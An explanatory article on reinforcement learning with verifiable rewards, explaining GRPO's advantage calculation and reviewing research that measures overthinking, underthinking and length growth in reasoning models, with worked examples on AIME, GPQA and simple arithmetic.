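# Overthinking, verbosity and entropy collapse in models trained with verifiable rewards

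## How verifiable-reward training works and why it might narrow a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and training makes right answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with the first successful use of RLVR, and most of the industry followed within months. Exam scores rose steeply, but RLVR also gained a reputation for narrowing models. Critics say these models reason at length about trivial questions, pad their answers, and produce nearly the same story or advice each time a user asks.

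### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This process, called sampling, can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

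A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2, about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature applies only when the model runs, but training changes the underlying probabilities, so a model that has become very sure of one token may keep choosing it at any ordinary temperature.

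The first and largest stage of training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert points out that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn the base model into an assistant in several further stages.

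Supervised fine-tuning comes first and teaches the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. When another model wrote those responses, the procedure is called distillation, and it can pass on habits as well as skills. A small model can learn a large model's way of reasoning without being trained with the checking program that shaped that reasoning.

The next stage is preference training, in which people (or another model) compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style.

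RLVR usually follows, replacing the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training chat models, which awarded 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Roughly half of its 30,000 or so prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a small program could test. The effects were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smaller of the two models in the main comparison rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and none of its other benchmark scores moved by as much as two points.

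*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek took straight from base model to RLVR, skipping both middle stages. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily longer. The outputs were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-domain question answering.

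The released model, R1, therefore went through a longer sequence: fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, RLVR, more fine-tuning on a mixture that included writing, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined checked answers with learned preference rewards. Scores from the intermediate versions show roughly what each stage contributed. The RLVR stage raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. It had a smaller effect on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies to everyday requests with those of a rival model, where the score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%. The last round added under two points on AIME and about 25 on AlpacaEval.

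### Traces, answers and tasks without a checker

R1-Zero's prompt template required it to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a question, and the final answer is the text addressed to the user. In an example from Lambert, R1 was asked for a short poem about a goldfish. Its trace lists possible images ("gilded bowl", "crystal globe"), considers a rhyme scheme and includes a reminder to avoid clichés. The final answer is the poem. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, given the same prompt, wrote its poem straight away.

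That request is also an open-ended task, because many poems would satisfy it and no program can check whether a given poem does. RLVR cannot train a model on such a task directly, since there is no answer to compare the poem with.

### One training step, with numbers

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods such as PPO, which Tülu 3 used, train a second model of similar size to estimate how well an output should score. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several outputs generated from the same prompt.

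Lambert illustrates checkable rewards with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20?", whose answer is 77. Suppose the model samples eight outputs and three of them end in 77. The checking program extracts the last number from each output and compares it with 77, giving three outputs a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The group's average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and its standard deviation is 0.484.

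Each output then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

For a correct output this is (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29. For a wrong one it is (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77. The algorithm gives every token in an output that output's advantage. It then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the tokens of the three correct outputs more probable and those of the five wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. (The original formula also divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens, which has consequences for length.)

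The size of the push depends on how many of the eight succeeded:

| Correct outputs of eight | Group average | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

When only one of the eight outputs for a hard problem is right, training strongly reinforces it. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the results don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

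Two mechanisms limit the update. Clipping stops reinforcing or discouraging a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a batch stops reinforcing a token in a correct output once the token's probability has risen from 0.30 to above 0.36. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. When the Tülu 3 developers weakened the penalty, their models drifted further from the starting point, and the average score across all benchmarks typically fell. According to Lambert, many later recipes for reasoning models have nonetheless dropped the penalty because their developers wanted the model to explore more widely over longer runs.

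Then the whole cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems.

### What the reward does not depend on

The three outputs that reached 77 may have used different methods. One might add the eight primes in order and stop. Another might add them in order, express doubt, and add them twice more. The third might pair them off (3 + 17 = 20, 7 + 13 = 20 and 11 + 19 = 30), then add the remaining 2 and 5. All three receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.29. Neither length nor style affects the score, even if the prose is barely readable.

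The program also scores each output separately, so the rewards don't depend on whether the correct outputs differ from one another. If all three had used the same method in the same words, the rewards would have been the same.

In practice, training recipes add a few reward terms besides correctness. Tülu 3's training subtracted 10 points when an output hit the token limit without finishing, and R1's gave small rewards for using the right tags and keeping to one language. These terms discourage some kinds of bad output but leave much else about the output unconstrained.

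Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, so the reasoning trace is not graded. But the update applies the same advantage to the trace's tokens as to the rest of the output. In the second of the three outputs above, it therefore reinforces the two needless re-additions exactly as much as the addition that produced the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this problem to the timing of the reward, which arrives only at the last token and so does not indicate which earlier steps earned it.

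Variety among outputs does have one familiar measure in this field, although an indirect one. It is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it: draw n outputs, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

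The fraction is the chance that k outputs, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. For the eight outputs on the primes question, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93.

A model gains from extra attempts only if the attempts differ. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the smaller versions, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. They attributed this to higher temperatures producing more diverse samples. A model that always gave the same output would score the same on pass@100 as on pass@1. GRPO also couldn't improve it, since eight identical outputs all have an advantage of zero.

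### The argument that RLVR narrows a model

The case against RLVR is spread across several papers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites studies reporting that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers and lowers its entropy, and one reporting that this narrowing harms performance on questions unlike those in training. Pan and colleagues list "diversity collapse" among the problems of this kind of training. Guo and colleagues concede that their own model, R1, still overthinks simple questions, meaning that it reasons excessively. Combined and extended to stories, advice and conversation, these claims form an argument with four premises.

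1. Rewarding only checked answers lengthens a model's reasoning and lowers its token entropy, which is the uncertainty in its choice of the next token.
2. Lower token entropy means that several outputs to the same prompt differ less from one another.
3. These changes carry over to prompts that have no checker.
4. On those prompts, the changes make the outputs worse.

Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true. The first combines two claims, that training lengthens reasoning and that it lowers entropy, but a training run could do one without the other. The first premise is also only about the reasoning trace, so the complaint about padded answers assumes that longer traces go with longer final answers.

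The second premise extends the argument from single tokens to whole outputs. Suppose a model is uncertain at one early word, which determines which of three methods it uses, and is then certain of the next 300 tokens. Its average token entropy is close to zero, but a user who asks the same question repeatedly will see three different solutions.

The third premise would fail if a model learned to behave one way on problems that look like mathematics and another way on a request for a poem, or if a later stage of training undid the change. For the fourth premise, whether less variety is a loss depends on the user. Someone who wants one good dinner recipe may never notice that the next person got the same one, but a teacher whose whole class asked for essay ideas will notice the repetition. Longer reasoning might improve a story, or it might only make the user wait longer for it.

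The third premise is also hard to test on released models, because RLVR is seldom the only post-training they received. R1 also had two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a round of preference rewards. Several leading open models of 2026 have an even more complicated history, because their developers train specialists separately, each with heavy reinforcement learning, and then distil them into a single model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. If such a model tells everyone the same story, verifiable rewards are one of several possible causes.

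## Overthinking: what it is and how it is measured

Hard problems often need long reasoning traces, so length alone is not a fault. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on three years of AIME problems. The models averaged 13% accuracy when they had to answer without reasoning and 67% with their full traces, which ran to about 13,000 tokens per problem. A small Qwen3 model rose from under 1% to 76%.

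Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. In the milder case, a correct answer stays correct and the extra reasoning only wastes time and money. Harmful overthinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Underthinking means stopping, or abandoning a line of thought, before solving a hard problem. The length of a trace does not show which of these has happened. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that incorrect AIME traces from a small Nvidia model contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct traces of similar length.

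### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of the problem. In its best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was asked for the sum of 2 and 3. Its output ran to 901 tokens and contained 13 solutions, where a solution is any stretch of text that states an answer. All 13 gave 5, and the first took 39 tokens. Later ones split the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

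Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of this waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of an output's tokens that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over N questions:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{F_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the whole output, and $F_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the output is correct and 0 otherwise. For the problem 2 + 3, the result is 39/901, or 4.3%.

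The second measure responds to an objection: solving a problem in several ways might be worthwhile even when the first way worked. Process efficiency therefore counts the tokens in every solution that uses a new strategy, $D_i$, whether or not the solution is correct:

$$\text{process efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i}{T_i}$$

GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies. The first solutions to use each strategy totaled 323 tokens, for a process efficiency of 35.8%. Even by this more generous standard, nearly two thirds of the output repeated earlier strategies.

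DeepSeek's R1 wrote much longer answers than Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, on both easy and hard problems, but it was much more accurate only on the hard ones. On ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems, R1 averaged 845 tokens and got 97.1% right, while Llama averaged 166 tokens and got 95.6%. On MATH500, which draws on high-school competitions, R1 averaged 2,704 tokens and got 96.4% right, while Llama averaged 553 tokens and got 75.4%. The two models differ in much besides reasoning, so this is only a rough comparison. R1's outcome efficiency was close to 50% on both sets.

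The models also produced more solutions for easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its total token count rose with difficulty. In more than 92% of outputs that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. These figures are for QwQ-32B-Preview and R1, both from the first generation of reasoning models, and later models may waste more or fewer tokens.

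Outcome efficiency cannot distinguish extra reasoning that is redundant from extra reasoning that makes the final answer wrong. Since $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the output is correct, an output that reaches the correct answer, 5, and then changes to 6 can score the same as one that stays with 5.

### Forcing an early answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, made that separation by forcing a model to answer partway through its trace. They let the model write its full trace, then split it into steps at the line breaks. They cut the trace off after each step and appended a sentence announcing that the answer had suddenly become clear, followed by the opening of an answer box. A second model extracted the answer, and they compared it with the correct one. The first correct prefix is the shortest opening portion of the trace, possibly empty, from which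 the forced answer is right. The steps after that prefix were wasted if the answer at the end of the trace is also right, and harmful if it is wrong.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen3 model got 55.8% right with its full traces, which averaged 125.5 steps. Stopping every trace at its first correct prefix would have raised accuracy to 77.9% and cut the average to 28.9 steps. The difference of 22.1 points is the harmful-overthinking rate. The rate was higher on AIME 2025, at 33.3%, but that exam has only 30 problems.

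Most of the paper concerns models that answer questions about images. Caldarella and colleagues had a judge model classify 4,842 harmful traces and found that most went wrong because the model misread the image or changed its answer without support. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly stated that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

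Some of these lost answers may have been lucky guesses. A trace with a hundred steps gives the model a hundred chances to hit the right option, and the measure stops at the first hit. The authors point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions, where a lucky guess is less likely (24% of solved samples), than on multiple-choice questions (11%). This is some evidence against luck, but the free-form questions may also have been harder to answer consistently.

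In one experiment, stopping each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps shortened the traces but lowered accuracy. Average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9 with a five-step rule and 5.1 with a two-step rule, while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and 63.2%. Accuracy should have risen if the rule were rescuing correct answers that models would otherwise talk themselves out of. However, a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. For example, if the successive forced answers are 77, 78, 78, 77 and 77, and 77 is correct, the two-step rule stops at the second 78, just before the trace returns to 77.

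The paper also reports that the harmful rate rose under early stopping, from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. The size of that rise is doubtful. By the paper's definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of traces that were correct at some point. That sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7% under the five-step rule, but stopping a trace early cannot make it reach a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. The figures presumably come from different samples or different counts. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that saving tokens didn't fix the problem.

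### One trace, cut at six points

Guan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by generating 16 answers at every cut instead of one. Their procedure, step-wise truncation probing, cuts a trace roughly every 256 tokens. At each cut k they record L(k), the number of reasoning tokens kept, and P(k), the share of the 16 answers that are correct. The reference point k\* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value, and n is the end of the trace. Two measures follow:

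$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)} \qquad \text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token trace for the earlier question about the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. The figures here are invented, and the cuts in the trace are evenly spaced to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Tokens kept | What the trace contains so far | Correct answers of 16 | P(k) |
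|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 4 | 0.25 |
| 200 | a list of the eight primes | 8 | 0.50 |
| 400 | their sum, 77 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 600 | the same addition again | 15 | 0.94 |
| 800 | a doubt about whether 1 is prime, which would give 78 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | a half-hearted dismissal of the doubt | 13 | 0.81 |

Accuracy first peaks at 400 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 1 − 400/1,000, or 60%. The accuracy degradation is 15/16 − 13/16, or 12.5 percentage points. The repeated addition wasted tokens, and the doubt about 1 lowered accuracy. If only one answer were sampled at each cut, the result would depend on chance. About 3 times in 16, the whole trace would count as harmful overthinking, and 1 time in 4, the first correct answer would appear to need no reasoning.

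Across 963 questions, with 16 traces per question from each of the six models, the average overthinking ratio was 64.3% and the average degradation was 9.03 points. A higher ratio did not imply greater degradation. MATH500 had the highest ratio (78.8%) but the lowest degradation (1.8 points), while GPQA had a ratio of 61.4% and a degradation of 17.0 points. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed in their ratios by about 20 points on average. *DyCon* (2026), which used a judge model instead of forced answers, reports similar results. In the models tested, the correct answer typically first appeared between a third and halfway through the trace, with wide variation.

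The headline numbers are probably too high. Degradation is measured from the best-scoring cut, so it can never be negative, and a cut that scores well by chance inflates it. When Guan and colleagues recalculated their results with only four answers per cut, the ratio rose to 74.7% and the degradation to 11.1 points. With twelve answers, they were 66.2% and 9.3 points, and both were still falling at sixteen.

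The formula also counts an entire trace as overthinking if it never leads to a correct answer, because the score is zero at every cut and the earliest "peak" is therefore at the beginning. An average ratio thus mixes needless rechecking of easy questions with failed attempts at hard ones.

### Underthinking, and a score for both faults

Failed attempts can also contain the beginnings of a solution. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7,681-token output in which QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought on one problem. In the first, which took 411 tokens, the model recognised that two equations resembled those of ellipses. Following this through would have given the answer, but the model dropped it, tried other approaches and then guessed.

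Their underthinking score averages over the N outputs that ended in a wrong answer:

$$\text{underthinking score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{G_i}{T_i}$$

$T_i$ is again the length of the whole output, and $G_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first line of thought that could have led to the right answer. If there was no such line of thought, $G_i$ equals $T_i$ and the output scores zero, because the model abandoned nothing promising. The ellipse example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946.

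More than 70% of the wrong outputs contained at least one promising line of reasoning. Two judge models identified these lines, and they were right about 82% of the time when checked against known cases. However, the judges could see the correct answer, which may have led them to rate some vague beginnings too highly. Like Chen and colleagues' study, this one covered only R1 and early QwQ models.

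Models that underthink in this sense can still write long outputs. Wrong outputs in the study contained 225% more tokens than right ones because the models kept changing approach. The same trace could show both underthinking and overthinking. If a forced answer after 411 tokens had been right, the rest of the ellipse output would count as harmful overthinking, but if the model had needed more algebra before answering, the output would count only as underthinking.

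*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "underthinking" in its plainer sense of too little reasoning to solve the problem, and scores it together with overthinking. The easy half of the test has 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimetres long a 1-metre steel rod is, and 133 easy mathematics problems. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those for which all eight sampled answers matched the reference. The hard half has 550 puzzles and 60 competition problems. A type of task qualified only if a small reasoning model beat a much larger non-reasoning model on it by more than 10 points.

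Hard questions earn ordinary accuracy. On the easy half, the authors first calculate the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t reasoning tokens, written OAA(t), and then average it over all limits up to 1,000:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{1000}\int_0^{1000} \text{OAA}(t)\,dt$$

A correct answer after T reasoning tokens scores 1 − T/1,000, or zero if T exceeds 1,000. Converting the steel rod's length correctly scores 0.8 after 200 tokens and zero, the same as a wrong answer, after 1,600. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two halves, a and b, calculated as 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower one.

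| Model | Easy half: accuracy | Easy half: reasoning tokens | Easy half: score | Hard half: accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o3 came first of 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The two Qwen3 rows are the most informative because they show the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning added 1.4 points on easy questions and 36.6 on hard ones. The model's overall score is still higher with reasoning off, largely because of the chosen limit of 1,000 tokens. The easy-half score also counts every reasoning token against the model, including those before the first correct answer.

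Some of the extra reasoning came from features of a question unrelated to its difficulty. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, traces grew by about 42 tokens per option. They also tried six combinations of a model and a method for shortening traces, and five lost accuracy on the hard half.

### A prudent check that changes nothing

Checking an answer once may be a sensible policy even though most checks achieve nothing. Outcome efficiency counts a check as waste if the first answer was already correct, but whether it was correct is uncertain before the check. In Chen and colleagues' results, the first solution was right in just over 92% of the outputs that contained a correct answer. In the remaining cases, under 8%, a later solution supplied the correct answer.

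*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as starting where the performance gain per additional unit of thought falls below a chosen threshold. The researchers divided traces into sub-thoughts, each of which proposes an answer, and measured accuracy over a set of date-arithmetic questions. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 84.8% after eight sub-thoughts and 85.1% after nine, so the ninth counts as overthinking if the threshold is one point but not if it is zero. They chose one point for this model and zero for a larger one after looking at the curves. The definition makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't determine how much extra accuracy justifies more thinking.

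Averages of this kind can also hide differences in how models reason. The larger model, Qwen3-235B, moved among several candidate answers, any of which might be correct. Its accuracy peaked early, and further reasoning often lowered it. Qwen3-32B usually reached the correct answer near the end and then verified it repeatedly, so its extra reasoning mostly just took more time.

The right number can appear in a trace before the model has solved the problem. A trace on the primes question might contain "perhaps 77, unless 1 counts as prime", and the model still has to settle whether 1 is prime. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, note that an answer may first appear inside an unfinished calculation or a provisional statement. They mark where the answer first appears but do not assume that everything after it is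 redundant.

### Questions with a missing premise

Some questions have no correct answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a premise from problems that had exactly one valid answer, so that they no longer did. Their simplest example is "What is the value of a?", with no other information. R1 reasoned about it for thousands of tokens and then answered 2.

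They also removed one necessary number from each of 582 grade-school problems. R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the intact versions and 3,246 on the broken ones. It abstained, meaning that it pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information, in only 16.5% of the broken cases. GPT-4o, which does not write a long trace, used about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained in 46.9% of the broken cases. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than either, at 55.7%.

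A measure based on the first correct answer works here only if "the question lacks a premise" counts as the correct answer. The ordinary definition then applies well. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early but did not commit to that judgement, and kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. For "What is the value of a?", asking for the rest of the question would have been shorter and more useful.

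### Stopping without the answer key

Every measure that looks for the first correct answer requires an answer key. A model in use has none, so the resulting gains are upper limits. Guan and colleagues calculated that an ideal rule, given the accuracy at each possible cut of each trace, could match the accuracy of complete reasoning with 14.2% of the tokens. The best rule that only chose between full reasoning and none for each question would need 71.4%. Three published stopping methods they tested all fell short of the corresponding ideal.

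Zhang and colleagues tested stopping after two consecutive self-verifications, a rule that a model could follow in practice. On the date questions, it halved the output of both models. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.2%, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Allowing a third verification raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 80.2%, with outputs still about 40% shorter than the originals. So verifications that look redundant to someone with the answer key may improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's.

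### The first correct answer to a request for a poem

Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended writing may need a different definition of correctness. For the short poem about a goldfish, the first correct answer might mean the first acceptable draft, which a capable model could write with no reasoning at all. All planning and revision would then count as overthinking, even if it replaced a cliché with a good image. Advice is difficult for a different reason, which is that it has no obvious point at which the answer is complete. A person who asks whether to leave a job may get a sensible reply at once, and further reasoning may then turn up a pension rule that changes the advice.

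One could instead replace P(k) with a quality score. This would involve cutting the trace at several points, generating several poems from each, and having readers rate the poems without knowing which cut point each came from, to find where the ratings stop rising. The marginal-return definition suits this approach because it needs only a score. However, the point where overthinking begins would then depend on the readers' taste, and rating poems individually would miss any loss of variety among them.

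The closest evidence comes from *ThoughtTerminator* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025), which uses 500 deliberately trivial prompts, including casual conversation and small writing tasks. GPT-4o marked the conversational and writing outputs against a list of requirements. Models that used more tokens on these tasks tended to score lower. But this compares different models, not shorter and longer versions of the same trace. Conciseness was also one of the requirements, so a wordy final answer would lose marks whether or not the reasoning behind it was too long.

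## Why rewarding correct answers lengthens reasoning

R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, although a reward for correct answers does not require long reasoning. Researchers have proposed several causes. Such a reward does not penalize extra tokens, common training algorithms penalize long wrong answers less than short ones, and many smaller models copied the length of the reasoning traces they were trained on. More than one of these causes can apply to the same model.

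### Tokens cost nothing

Suppose a model solves a type of problem 60% of the time, and a 200-token check at the end raises this to 62%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the check adds 0.02 to the average reward. Outputs that contain it will have slightly higher advantages, so training makes checking more common. If each token carried a penalty, the check would be worth adding only if that penalty were below 0.0001 (0.02 divided by 200). Without a penalty, any check that sometimes helps is worth adding, however long it is.

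A check that never changes the answer doesn't raise the reward, so the argument explains why training wouldn't remove such checks, but not why it would add them. Explaining why a model writes 13 solutions to 2 + 3 also requires assuming that a habit learned on hard problems carries over to easy ones. This is plausible, since the model can't look up the correct answer when it finishes its first attempt.

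R1-Zero is the usual example because its reward had no term for length. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's use of "wait" rose suddenly partway through training. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers doubled the cap on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old cap had probably been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded, in which case some of the added length was useful.

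*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 competition problems. Even before any reinforcement learning, the base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's try again" in some answers. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. The survey by Hu and colleagues also cites research showing that reflection mostly confirms the first answer.

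Training without a length penalty doesn't always lead to longer outputs, either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning sharply shortened the outputs of vision-language models already trained as assistants, while accuracy improved. When the researchers rewarded length itself, outputs grew but accuracy barely changed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO training shrank outputs almost to nothing, because the model learned to answer without reasoning. Whether models produce long traces when length isn't penalized seems to depend on whether reasoning improves scores on the training problems.

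The audio study also tested the effect of a length penalty directly. Its full method adds a reward for good reasoning steps and a penalty on length. Removing only the penalty made outputs grow out of control without a matching gain in accuracy. The lack of a length penalty can therefore lengthen outputs, at least when the reward also favours visible reasoning steps. R1-Zero's reward did not grade its reasoning, so it remains plausible but unproven that the lack of a penalty explains the growth in its outputs.

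### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues pointed out that GRPO's division by output length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short one receives −0.01 and each token in the long one receives −0.001, so training discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

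| Output | Tokens | Advantage | Per token, GRPO | Per token, fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The last column shows their correction, which divides every output by the same constant, such as the maximum output length. The corrected algorithm, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

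Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this explanation is incomplete because a longer output has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up, so both wrong answers in the example total −1. They focus instead on the special token that ends an output. A negative advantage makes that token less likely where the output stopped, so the model is more likely to continue next time. A positive advantage makes stopping there more likely. The two explanations are compatible. GRPO's division gives the ending token −0.01 after 100 tokens and −0.001 after 1,000, so training discourages wrong answers from ending early more than from ending late.

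The size of this effect depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that harder training problems push length up because they produce more wrong outputs. But when a group has more wrong outputs, each of them also gets an advantage closer to zero. In the earlier primes example, the advantages of the three correct outputs total +3.87, and those of the five wrong ones total −3.87. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes from this kind of balance that the length bias is minor in GRPO. It reports a stronger bias in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens.

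Liu and colleagues tested the correction by training a small Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with each version of the algorithm. Length rose along with reward under both. Under GRPO, length kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers with about the same accuracy. A Llama model with extra training on mathematical text showed a similar difference in length. The comparison is good evidence that GRPO's formula causes some of the growth, especially in wrong answers. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, and it doesn't explain the early growth.

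Two smaller results are consistent with this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. The increase is only 5%, but it was measured early in training.

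Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. The implementations divided by output length, although PPO's formula does not. Some apparent replications of R1-Zero's growth in output length used PPO and therefore shared the problem. It is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero itself, since the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

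### Negative rewards under PPO

PPO's second model predicts the final score at each token. PPO computes a token's advantage from later changes in that prediction and from the final reward, giving less weight to those further ahead. A setting called λ controls how quickly the weight falls. When λ is 0.95, a common value, the final reward gets full weight at the last token, about 60% ten tokens earlier, and under 1% a hundred tokens earlier. Over the whole output, these weights add up to about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

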